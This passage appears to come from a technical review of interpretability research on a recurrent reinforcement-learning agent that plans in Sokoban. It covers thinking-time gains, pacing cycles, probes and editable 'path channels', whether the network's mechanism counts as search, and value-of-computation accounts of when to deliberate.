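where h<sub>t</sub> is everything the agent has observed so far, π(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken, g<sub>t</sub> is the return that followed and v(h<sub>t</sub>) is the return the value function had predicted. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise the logarithm fastest. An action that leads to more reward than predicted therefore becomes more probable. Nothing in this rule asks the network to predict the next board or compare two routes. If it learns to do so, that is because doing so earned more reward.

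In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network in much the same way. Both groups used the unfiltered set of 900,000 randomly generated levels.

To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues took a small DRC network, erased its memory at every time step, and kept the newly generated levels that it couldn't solve in ten attempts. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) network failed ten times. The medium set is a good place to look for a benefit from thinking time, because the network that failed its levels couldn't carry a computation from one step to the next.

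### Three behavioural signs of planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, including how well their network, DRC(3,3), generalized. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfiltered levels it had never seen, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent that runs simulations in an explicit learned model. Its solve rate fell by only 3.5 points when the number of boxes rose from the four it had trained on to seven. The rate for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once, fell by 18.5 points.

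When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. DRC(3,3)'s small gap suggests that it did more than memorize a solution to each training level.

These results don't show that the network computes consequences when it acts. A large ResNet, an image-processing network with no memory between steps, solved 96% of the same unfiltered test levels. A network could solve many levels without lookahead by using general rules about boxes, walls and corners. Explicit search also still did better on the hard set, where a tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) policy solved 94% of levels in ten hours, while the larger DRC(9,1) solved 80% in under 48 minutes of testing.

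The test with extra thinking time is more informative because it changes only the amount of computation before the first move, while the network's weights and the level stay the same.

### How much the extra steps add

Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten thinking steps at the start of each. The success rate rose by about five percentage points. A simpler recurrent network, whose internal state was not laid out as a grid, showed no such gain, so seeing the first picture several times doesn't help every network with a memory. But the simpler network also played much worse, and may not have learned any computation worth continuing.

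In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised success by 4.7 percentage points on the medium validation set of 50,000 levels. With more than 16 steps, success fell slightly. Their network solved 76.6% of these levels at the end of training, so the six steps cut failures by about a fifth. The network runs nine layer updates before any action, and six thinking steps add 54 more.

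The reported number of steps differs slightly between papers. In their 2025 paper on the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues give the same 4.7-point gain for showing it the first observation ten times, while the 2024 paper gives six. Six is better supported because the 2024 paper measured success at a range of thinking times. The figure of ten may come from the original 2019 experiment, which tried at most ten steps.

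Bush and colleagues trained a third version of DRC(3,3) and gave it between zero and five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels. It solved more levels of both kinds with thinking steps than without. The network received a symbolic description of the board instead of a picture and always took its most probable action, so the benefit does not depend on image processing or on luck in sampling actions.

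They also tested networks that arrange the same nine updates differently. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once, solved an extra 5.3% of medium levels. DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times, gained only 0.8%, even though five thinking steps gave it 45 more passes through that layer. So more repetition is of little use unless the layers have learned something that improves when repeated. But this comparison uses only one network of each kind, and if the test used 1,000 levels, as the main one did, a gain of 0.8% is only eight levels.

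Much longer thinking times rarely helped. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final part of their network so it could play on boards of other sizes, then tested it on collections of levels designed by people, with between 2 and 128 thinking steps. On most collections, two to four steps helped a little, and adding more did not help. The network needed 128 steps to solve one level, but it solved another with up to 16 steps and failed with 32 or more. On zigzag levels, in which the agent must push boxes through winding lanes, the network solved every board up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones however many steps it took.

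A complete search would solve any of these levels with enough time and memory, but the DRC network's computation seems to settle after a few steps, whether or not its answer is right. Long waits can make the network perform worse, for reasons that are unclear. It may have rarely encountered a board that stayed unchanged for so long during training, so its internal state may drift into conditions it never learned to handle.

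### Why thinking time rescues some levels

The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing early mistakes that can't be undone. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them. On these levels, the network without extra steps placed its first box on a target about four steps too early, and much sooner than it did on average. With six thinking steps, it no longer did so.

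Putting a box on a target earns a point immediately, but the box can then block another box. In one level the paper describes, the agent began by moving a box one square to the right. When it later pushed a second box towards its target, it cut off a third. Given six thinking steps, it moved the second box first, which left room for the other two.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels around this kind of mistake. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor. The agent has to push that box out of the way, enter the corridor, and push the far box onto its target. The network solved none of the levels without thinking time, but solved the vast majority when given a few thinking steps.

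This effect is much larger than the five points on medium levels, so the result depends strongly on the choice of test. The 200 levels are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, with eight versions of each, and all contain the same trap. They show that extra computation can reverse a tempting first move, but they give little evidence of how often such traps occur in ordinary play.

Levels that the network solved only after extra thinking steps also tended to need more moves. Taufeeque and colleagues measured this by finding the shortest solution to each level with A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the positions with the lowest sum of moves already made and estimated moves remaining. They estimated the remaining moves as the total distance from each box to its nearest target.

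Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network didn't generally need more time on levels where A\* has to examine more positions, although there was a weak correlation among the levels that needed the most thinking. They conclude that the network works differently from A\*, which seems right but doesn't rule out another kind of search. The number of positions A\* examines depends heavily on its crude distance estimate, which ignores walls and blocked boxes, so different levels would be difficult for a search that evaluated positions better.

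Extra time did not always improve play. In one medium level, the network found a solution with or without it, but took a longer route after thinking because it placed one box and then had to walk back for the others. In another, thinking time stopped the network from wandering back and forth before touching a box.

### How the effect changes during training

Taufeeque and colleagues saved copies of their network at many points in its two billion steps of training and compared each copy's success with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of training, and it grew a little until about 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Bush and colleagues checked their own network every million steps for the first 50 million and also saw the benefit emerge in that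 period.

Meanwhile, the network's ordinary play kept improving. The table shows the share of levels solved without thinking steps, with a ResNet for comparison.

| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered levels | DRC(3,3), medium levels | ResNet, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

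Between 100 million and 2 billion training steps, DRC(3,3) gained 29 points on medium levels, while the benefit of extra thinking time hardly grew and then shrank. Most of the later progress must therefore have come from better use of the computation it already did before and between moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the decline on medium levels occurs because the network develops better rules of thumb for when to think, and so becomes less short-sighted without help. Forced thinking steps would then partly duplicate what it already does.

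A simpler explanation is that fewer unsolved levels were left for extra thinking time to help with. The network failed 52% of medium levels at 100 million steps and 23% at the end. If thinking time had solved a constant share of those failed levels, its benefit in percentage points would have fallen by more than half. The benefit fell more slowly than that, so thinking time may have solved a growing share of the remaining failures. On hard levels, where far more failures remained, the benefit did not decline. Amortization could also have contributed, if the network learned to recognize immediately some traps that it had earlier needed several steps to detect. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

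### Walking in circles

If the network needs more time than one step allows, it might learn to gain time through its actions. The agent trained by Taufeeque and colleagues had no action for standing still and received a penalty of 0.1 for every move, but it sometimes walked in a small circle back to where it started without touching a box. They call this pacing, and argue that training favoured it because it gives the network time to compute before it commits to a course of action.

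The network made 13,702 such cycles on the medium validation levels, with overlapping cycles merged. If it was run on all 50,000 levels, that is roughly one cycle for every four levels. Most began within the first five steps, when an irreversible mistake would do the most damage and the network has had the least time to compute.

To see what happened inside the network during these cycles, they used a probe that reads where the agent is going to push each box. They computed an F1 score for each reading against the pushes the agent later made. They then compared every step in a cycle with a step at the same point of another episode in which the agent was not in a cycle. The figures below are for the hard levels.

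| | In cycles | At matched steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Rise in F1 score per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tended to start circling when its plan was still poor, and the plan then improved 60% faster than usual. The faster improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a poor plan has more room to improve and the comparison matched steps by time, not by the quality of the plan. As a share of the distance left to a perfect score, the two rates are almost equal, at about 2.0% and 1.9% per step. The network may be doing the same computation in both cases, with circling only giving it more steps.

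Replacing cycles with thinking time gives stronger evidence that most cycles help by giving the network more time to compute, rather than through the movement itself. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. In a second test, they held the agent still just before a cycle for as many steps as the cycle would have lasted. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path it had originally taken after the cycle for 30 steps or more, which is the median length of a solution on the training levels.

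They also retrained the network with a fifth action, standing still. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for standing still was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. They trained three networks at each penalty for 800 million steps. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it. But the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed about the same or fell slightly, because standing still replaced walking in circles. If the agents had merely been attracted to the smaller penalty, the total should have risen.

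Taufeeque and colleagues describe most of the cycles as deliberate but accept that a minority may be accidents. A quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps, and the plan often improved no faster during a cycle than outside one. Some cycles may come from a change of plan. On a hand-made level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, came back, and went left. This counts as a cycle, but the agent was switching plans after starting to act on one, not pausing to compute. Time to think removed only about 60% of the early cycles in the smaller DRC(1,1), which Taufeeque and colleagues take as a sign that more of its cycles are accidental.

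The circling could also fall somewhere between deliberate and accidental. A network whose plan is still unsettled may have no strong preference for any direction, and training would then push it towards whichever harmless action carries the smallest penalty. It would circle when it can only move and stand still when that is penalised less, much as the retrained agents did, without any internal signal that it needs more time. One probe result fits this interpretation. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict from the activations whether the agent was currently in a cycle, and the F1 score was only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The substitution tests show that the extra steps are useful, but not that the network detects when it needs them.

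## What is the plan inside the Sokoban network, and is it found by search?

The DRC network represents most of its box pushes before it makes them, and experimenters can change the pushes by editing that representation. Whether it finds its plan by search depends on how strictly one defines search. The network extends several partial routes at once and drops those that run into obstacles, but nobody has found it comparing the expected reward of complete plans.

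### Reading a plan from the board

The network keeps a block of numbers for every square, so a probe can ask the same question of each square in turn. The most useful question has been whether the agent will later push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. A linear probe gives each answer k a score

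l<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> · g

where g is the list of numbers stored at the square and w<sub>k</sub> is a list of weights for that answer. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The answer with the highest score wins. To train the probe, researchers let the agent finish many levels, record what happened on each square, and adjust the weights until the scores predict it. Drawing the answers as arrows gives a map of the plan, in which a chain of arrows usually leads from a box to a target.

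Bush and colleagues probed their DRC(3,3) network for this concept and for a second one, the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. Each probe took 32 numbers per square as input and had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes of the same kind trained on the board alone did far worse. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the board probes a lot but the network probes hardly at all. The network had apparently already gathered, at each square, the information it needed about that square's future.

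Accurate predictions alone don't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. For example, if boxes in corridors nearly always move along the corridor, a probe could predict their direction from numbers that represent only the walls, and editing those numbers might not affect the agent's next push.

Bush and colleagues made their edits by adding the probe's weights for the desired answer to the numbers at a square. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit in 2024:

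h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the original activation, p holds the probe's weights for the desired direction, ‖p‖ is the length of p, and α is the target score for the probe. The formula makes the smallest change to h that raises the score to α, and leaves h unchanged if the score is already at least α. The experimenters also set the scores of the other answers to zero.

### What happens when experimenters edit the plan

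Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. As before, each set contained 25 designs in eight orientations. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the "never" weights to the squares of the short route, and the weights for one direction to a single square at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

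| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edits | Box's route | Box's route, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied enormously from one random probe to another. Disturbing the activations along the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the edit represents. The "never" edits did contribute, since success fell without them, especially for the agent's own path. But in the paper's illustrated examples, the probe decoded a whole new route from the network after the edits, although the experimenters had marked only its first square. Merely disrupting the old plan would probably not produce a new route.

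Edits could also improve the agent's play. In the corridor levels that the network fails without thinking time, the experimenters marked either that the agent would step into the corridor or that it would push the nearby box out of the way. In the second layer, marking the step was highly successful at getting the network to solve these levels, while marking the push worked no better than a random edit. In the third layer, marking the push was much more successful than marking the step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects the conflict between the two plans in or just after the second layer, and then corrects the box's route.

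These were simple levels designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues made their edits on the standard hard set, where a wrong push more often ruins the level. Their probes took 192 numbers per square as input, from all three layers. The researchers left out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming. The table includes two probes that predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next.

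| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect of edits | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of edits after which the agent acted as the edit specified. The best-case score is more lenient and allows for deadlocks. Only the box-direction probe had a strong effect by either measure. The next-box probe predicted quite well, but editing along its weights changed little, so the numbers it uses may mostly be by-products of the plan.

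The box-direction probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Fifty steps is longer than the median solution on the training levels, so this is good evidence that the plan covers much of the level. Some of those moves are presumably easy to predict, though, because the walls allow no alternative.

The network can change its plan during a level. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used edits to force a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped, the network abandoned that route and formed a shorter plan. It must therefore keep computing during the level rather than simply carrying out a stored first plan, although this result alone doesn't show what kind of computation it does.

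### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues read the plan after each of the 15 internal passes the network makes over five thinking steps. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the plan matched the agent's later behaviour better as the passes went on. In hand-made levels where the arrows are easy to follow, short chains of arrows appeared next to boxes and targets. These chains grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and several could grow in the same pass.

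Plans also changed when they were flawed. In one level, the network first planned to push a box straight down into a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few passes, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced the first one. In another level, the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. The plan for the other box then switched to a free target.

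The network doesn't always resolve such conflicts. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

The best behavioural evidence that plans grow step by step comes from another corridor experiment. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels with each of four corridor lengths, all with the same trap as the earlier corridor levels. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one step at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. Each extra step thus let the network handle a corridor about four squares longer. This would be expected if the network extends a route backward from the far end and changes its first push only when the route reaches the entrance. It is not obvious why a stored reaction to sealed corridors would take longer in proportion to their length.

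Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during a level. In all five published examples in which a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. Five chosen examples can't give a reliable rate, but a planner that kept comparing routes should have switched to the shorter one each time. The researchers conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for alternatives.

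The network still planned how to connect boxes to targets when there was no agent on the board, although in some of these levels the plan later disappeared. The network had never seen such a board in training, so this supports the idea of a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets. The disappearing plans suggest that the procedure becomes unstable in conditions far from its training.

### Path channels: the plan without a probe

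In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that one can read the plan without training a probe. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels, and the researchers inspected every one.

| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future box pushes in one direction | 20 |
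| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups are called path channels. If a "box right" channel is strongly active on a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed right. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may pass through the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one has happened, after which it appears in a short-term channel.

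Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 2024 probe's best-case score of 82.5%. Editing the agent channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. This score was lower than the one for boxes partly because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one. The network computes the box channels first, then copies their routes into the agent channels, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand, and adds the steps needed to reach those squares. This helps explain why edits to the box plan had so much more effect in the earlier experiments.

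To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values these channels had stored on the previous step. The channels could still recompute their values from the current picture and the rest of the network. Erasing the stored values of all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the stored plan, but the other channels also contribute, and more than half of those have no known function.

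### How the network extends and prunes routes

Because the channels have clear meanings, the researchers could look at the weights that connect them. These weights form kernels, small grids that the network applies identically at every square. A kernel determines how activity on one square affects the squares around it.

The board below is simpler than those in the paper, but it shows the mechanism. Lower-case letters mark floor squares on two possible routes from the box (B) to the target (T), and A is the agent.

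```
#######
#A....#
#.Bab.#
#.c#d.#
#.efT.#
#.....#
#######
```

The box can go right along the top and then down (through a, b and d), or down and then right (through c, e and f). Both routes take four pushes, and the agent has room to make all of them.

First, kernels applied to the input image activate path channels near the box and the target. The box's square becomes active for both "right" and "down". Next to the target, square d becomes active for "down" and square f for "right", because pushing a box down from d or right from f would put it on the target.

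Then the plan extension kernels lengthen these pieces. A "right" push from B would move the box to a, so a forward kernel makes "right" active there too. In the same way, "down" spreads from B to c. Backward kernels work from the other end, spreading "down" from d to b and "right" from f to e. The pieces now join up:

| Route | Pushes, in order |
|---|---|
| Upper | B right, a right, b down, d down |
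| Lower | B down, c down, e right, f right |

The kernels for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue. Near targets and obstacles, other weights add negative values that stop a chain from extending past the target or into a wall.

The box can't leave its square in two directions at once, so "right" and "down" now compete. Each short-term direction channel suppresses the others on the same square. As an example with invented numbers, suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and each pass adds half of the gap between them to the larger value and subtracts the same amount from the smaller. The gap doubles on each pass, so after four passes it has grown from 0.04 to 0.64, with "down" at 0.82 and "right" at 0.18. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues saw a slightly stronger plan suppress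 the other within a couple of steps. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both plans stayed active.

Now suppose that square d, on the upper route, is a wall. The network puts a negative value there. The extension kernels pass negative values along a chain as well as positive ones, so the value spreads from d to b, then to a and the box. This weakens "right" on the box's square, and "down" wins even if it started slightly weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking because the network removes part of one route and another replaces it.

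They tested this on a large level where the chain from the target first took a wrong turn and hit a wall. Normally, the negative value at the wall weakened the wrong turn, another branch grew, and the network found the solution. When they forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

They then repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as competition between directions.

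### Is this search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search. Bush and colleagues thought its planning strongly resembled bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once. The 2025 paper also describes the mechanism as bidirectional search. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what should count as evaluating a plan.

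The 2024 definition of search requires an agent to generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best, though it may evaluate them using rules of thumb or a partial model. At the time, the group had not found several plans represented at once or any mechanism for choosing between them. They had also looked for the value of each plan and had not found it.

That last attempt used a probe trained to predict the network's own value estimate. The probe explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the estimate when it read the whole board, and 41.0% to 79.2% when it read single squares, depending on the layer. The researchers saw no sign that the single-square probe was picking up the values of different plans. A probe that read only each activation's average across the board did almost as well as the whole-board probe. The researchers suggest that the probe was indirectly counting the squares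 the agent would step on, which nearly determines the remaining reward because every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The network could therefore estimate its reward from a plan it has already formed, without using that estimate to choose the plan.

The path-channel results change the answer to the first requirement. Two routes can be active at the same time, and competition between directions selects one. The group had been unable to find this kind of mechanism a year earlier.

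The evidence on evaluation is more mixed. The extension kernels encode where a box will end up after a push, so they form part of a model, and negative values mark some routes as impossible. The network therefore computes some consequences of its possible actions and rejects plans because of them. This meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning and is more than looking up a stored move.

But the network doesn't seem to select routes by their expected reward. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a level that had a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target. They started the network with both routes drawn to two squares short of completion. The longer route won because its activation was stronger when it arrived. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the shorter route won. A planner that compared expected rewards would have chosen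 the 7-square route both times.

The network usually picks short routes even without comparing values, because its kernels extend every route at a similar speed and the shortest tends to connect first. Breadth-first search finds the shortest route through a maze in much the same way. It explores all routes at an equal rate and stops when one reaches the goal, without calculating a value for any of them. If that counts as search, the lack of a value comparison does not seem to disqualify the Sokoban network.

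However, breadth-first search keeps every route it hasn't ruled out, and will find a solution if there is one. The Sokoban network suppresses a route as soon as a rival becomes stronger, and may never return to it. It is biased toward straight lines and has built-in biases toward some directions over others. It can also settle on a bad plan and keep it no matter how long it waits.

| Requirement | What the network does | Met? |
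|---|---|---|
| Generates several plans | Extends several partial routes at once | Yes |
| Evaluates their outcomes | Predicts box positions and rejects blocked routes, but doesn't estimate each plan's reward | Partly |
| Selects the plan with the highest value | Selects the most active route, usually the first to connect | Only if activation counts as value |

The network's planning is probably best described as a limited search for workable routes. MuZero's search also estimates the return from each option and selects for higher returns. This difference often doesn't matter in Sokoban, since most of the reward comes from finishing the level at all. It would matter more in a task where workable plans vary widely in return, because the first one found could be a poor choice.

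Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that path activations act as an internal value function, because positive and negative signals spread along a route and determine which action the network takes. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They accept that the activations don't represent the penalty for each step, and that the preference for short routes comes only from how fast chains grow. The experiments support the claim that the network plans internally, but the case for an internal value function is weaker, because the activations could represent how well supported a route is without representing how good it would be to follow.

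### How far the result extends

Taufeeque and colleagues mainly analyzed one trained network, but they found similar structures in four others that they trained from different random starting points. Using an automatic method, they identified 28 to 36 planning channels in each of these four and 38 in the original. All four had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. In the original network, this competition appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training and within the period when most of the benefit from extra thinking time emerged.

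A smaller network, DRC(1,1), also represents a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on it that reached an F1 score of 72.3. The plan improved with thinking steps but was less accurate for moves far in the future, which fits the network's weaker play on levels that need long plans.

The ResNet is a more revealing comparison because it has no memory and starts from scratch at every step. A probe on its activations reached an F1 score of 84.5 and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, so a network doesn't need recurrence to represent a long plan. The plan became more accurate over the first few layers, but it didn't improve from one step to the next as it does in the DRC networks. These results don't show how the ResNet forms its plan. Its layers might extend routes as the DRC does, or they might recognize familiar arrangements.

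Larger boards test whether the DRC learned a general procedure or one that only fits its training levels. To run the network on other board sizes, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final part, but the replacement chose the same action as the original only 77.9% of the time on medium levels. With the replacement, the network solved 221 of 486 human-designed levels that fit within the training size of ten by ten (counting the outer walls), and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The larger levels are also harder in other ways, so the drop isn't due to size alone.

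The path channels explain why the network fails on long zigzag levels. Activation fades as a route grows, and on very large boards the plan can't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The network learned on small boards, so its kernels only had to be strong enough for short distances. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's internal state by 1.2. Without any retraining, the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before, and a 40-by-40 version of the level they had used to study backtracking. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4 for the large level, but the detailed account in the appendix gives 1.2.)

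This is strong evidence that the network learned a procedure for extending routes and didn't just memorize arrangements of walls. If it had only stored solutions to small boards, slightly stronger weights shouldn't have helped it solve a board with 16 times the area. But the researchers couldn't remove all of the procedure's limits. Even the strengthened plans faded on much larger boards, and with a factor of 1.4 on a 40-by-40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

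The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps, but the known mechanism doesn't explain when it switches. Moving the agent's starting position by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can also change the plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

There is less evidence from other games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. They trained a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line. They also found that activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. A chess policy can therefore do some lookahead in a single forward pass, which makes it harder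 to assume that a policy without search only retrieves cached answers. But as Bush and colleagues point out, the chess study didn't investigate whether the network can plan more generally. Following one strong line for a few moves is also a narrower ability than generating several lines and choosing between them.

Bush and colleagues report preliminary probe results suggesting that a DRC agent also plans in Mini PacMan, a small maze game. But Sokoban is unusually well suited to the planning method the network learned in Sokoban. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route from each end, the whole board is visible, and a plan is easy to lay out on a grid that matches the network's internal layout. Many tasks have none of these features, and Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

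## When should an agent think again instead of trusting its cached answer?

An agent should think again when the likely improvement in its next action is worth more than the time and computation needed to find it. If more thought would almost certainly lead to the same action, the agent should act at once. A trained MuZero usually keeps about nine tenths of its score without search, so it could probably skip the search on most moves and lose very little.

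### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this idea precise in 1991. They defined the value of computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the cost of the computation. For one round of thinking followed by an action, it is

value of computation = E[max<sub>a</sub> U(a | b′)] − max<sub>a</sub> U(a | b) − cost

Here b is the agent's current beliefs, b′ is its beliefs after thinking, and U(a | b) is the return it expects from action a given beliefs b. The first term is the value of the action the agent would choose after thinking, averaged over what the thinking might reveal. The second is the value of the action it would choose now. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent should therefore stop thinking and take the best action it knows when no computation has a positive value.

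Suppose an agent's cached values are 10 for action A and 9 for action B. Thinking would reveal B's true value, which has a 20% chance of being 12 and an 80% chance of being 8.25. Without thinking, the agent takes A and expects 10. If it thinks first, it takes B when B is worth 12 and A otherwise, so it expects 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.4, a gain of 0.4 before accounting for the time and compute that thinking uses.

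Now suppose B is worth either 9.9 or 0, with the average still at 9. The agent is much less certain about B than before, but thinking has no value because the agent will choose A in either case. It can therefore be rational to rely on a cached policy even when the cached values behind it are rough, as long as they rank the right action first.

The formula is hard to apply in practice. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so researchers often consider only the immediate benefit of each one. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) calls this shortcut myopic, because it assumes that the agent will act right after the next computation. A myopic agent can stop thinking too soon. In Bush and colleagues' longest Sokoban corridors, the network typically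 needed three thinking steps to avoid the trap. If the first two steps left the chosen move unchanged, a myopic agent would assign no value to either and never reach the third.

The agent also has to estimate the benefit of thinking before it thinks, usually from the same cached values that it may need to correct. KataGo often predicted a win with over 99% confidence until just before it lost its ring of stones. A rule based on that estimate would have kept it from thinking longer.

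### How animals and people choose

Neuroscientists and psychologists ask a similar question about brains, which seem to use both cached values and fresh planning. Three influential accounts differ on what the brain compares when deciding whether to plan.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-Based Competition between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*, proposed a model in which a caching system and a planning system each estimate the value of every action and track how uncertain that estimate is. The less uncertain system controls the choice. Early on, this tends to be the planning system, because it makes better use of limited experience. After long training, the cached values become reliable, while planning still has errors from the approximations needed to search a large tree. The model doesn't take into account whether planning would change the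 choice.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) did include that question, in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Their model compares the expected gain from learning an action's exact value with the reward the animal gives up while it deliberates. The reward given up is R̄ × τ, where R̄ is the animal's average reward per unit of time and τ is the planning time. In the first example above, the gain is 0.4, so an animal that normally receives a reward of 0.1 per second should be willing to deliberate for up to four seconds. The model assumes that planning gives the exact answer, which overstates the accuracy of MuZero's search because that search depends on a learned model and cached leaf values.

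In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) proposed that people choose between planning and cached values by comparing the reward each would earn in the current task, minus the mental effort it takes. They tested this by raising the stakes on some trials. People planned more on those trials in a task where planning earned more than cached values, but not in a task where the two earned about the same. If people simply tried harder whenever more reward was available, they should have planned more in both tasks.

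### What a pause is worth in Sokoban

We can estimate both sides of the formula for the Sokoban network that walks in circles to gain time. Six extra moves add a total penalty of 0.6, at 0.1 per move. On medium levels, six thinking steps raise the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points.

Solving a level that the network would otherwise have failed adds 11 to its reward, 10 for finishing and 1 for the last box, if the other three boxes reach their targets either way. It could also avoid 90 steps of penalties, worth another 9, because a failed level runs for 120 steps and the median solution on the training levels takes 30.

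| | Gain per rescued level | Average gain per level | Net of the 0.6 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rewards only | 11 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| With 90 steps saved | 20 | 0.94 | +0.34 |

These figures are averages over all medium levels and ignore discounting. They also assume that six steps of walking help as much as six steps of standing still. The 90-step saving is probably too high, because the levels the agent solves only with extra thinking tend to have longer solutions. Pausing on every medium level would therefore save about as many steps as it uses.

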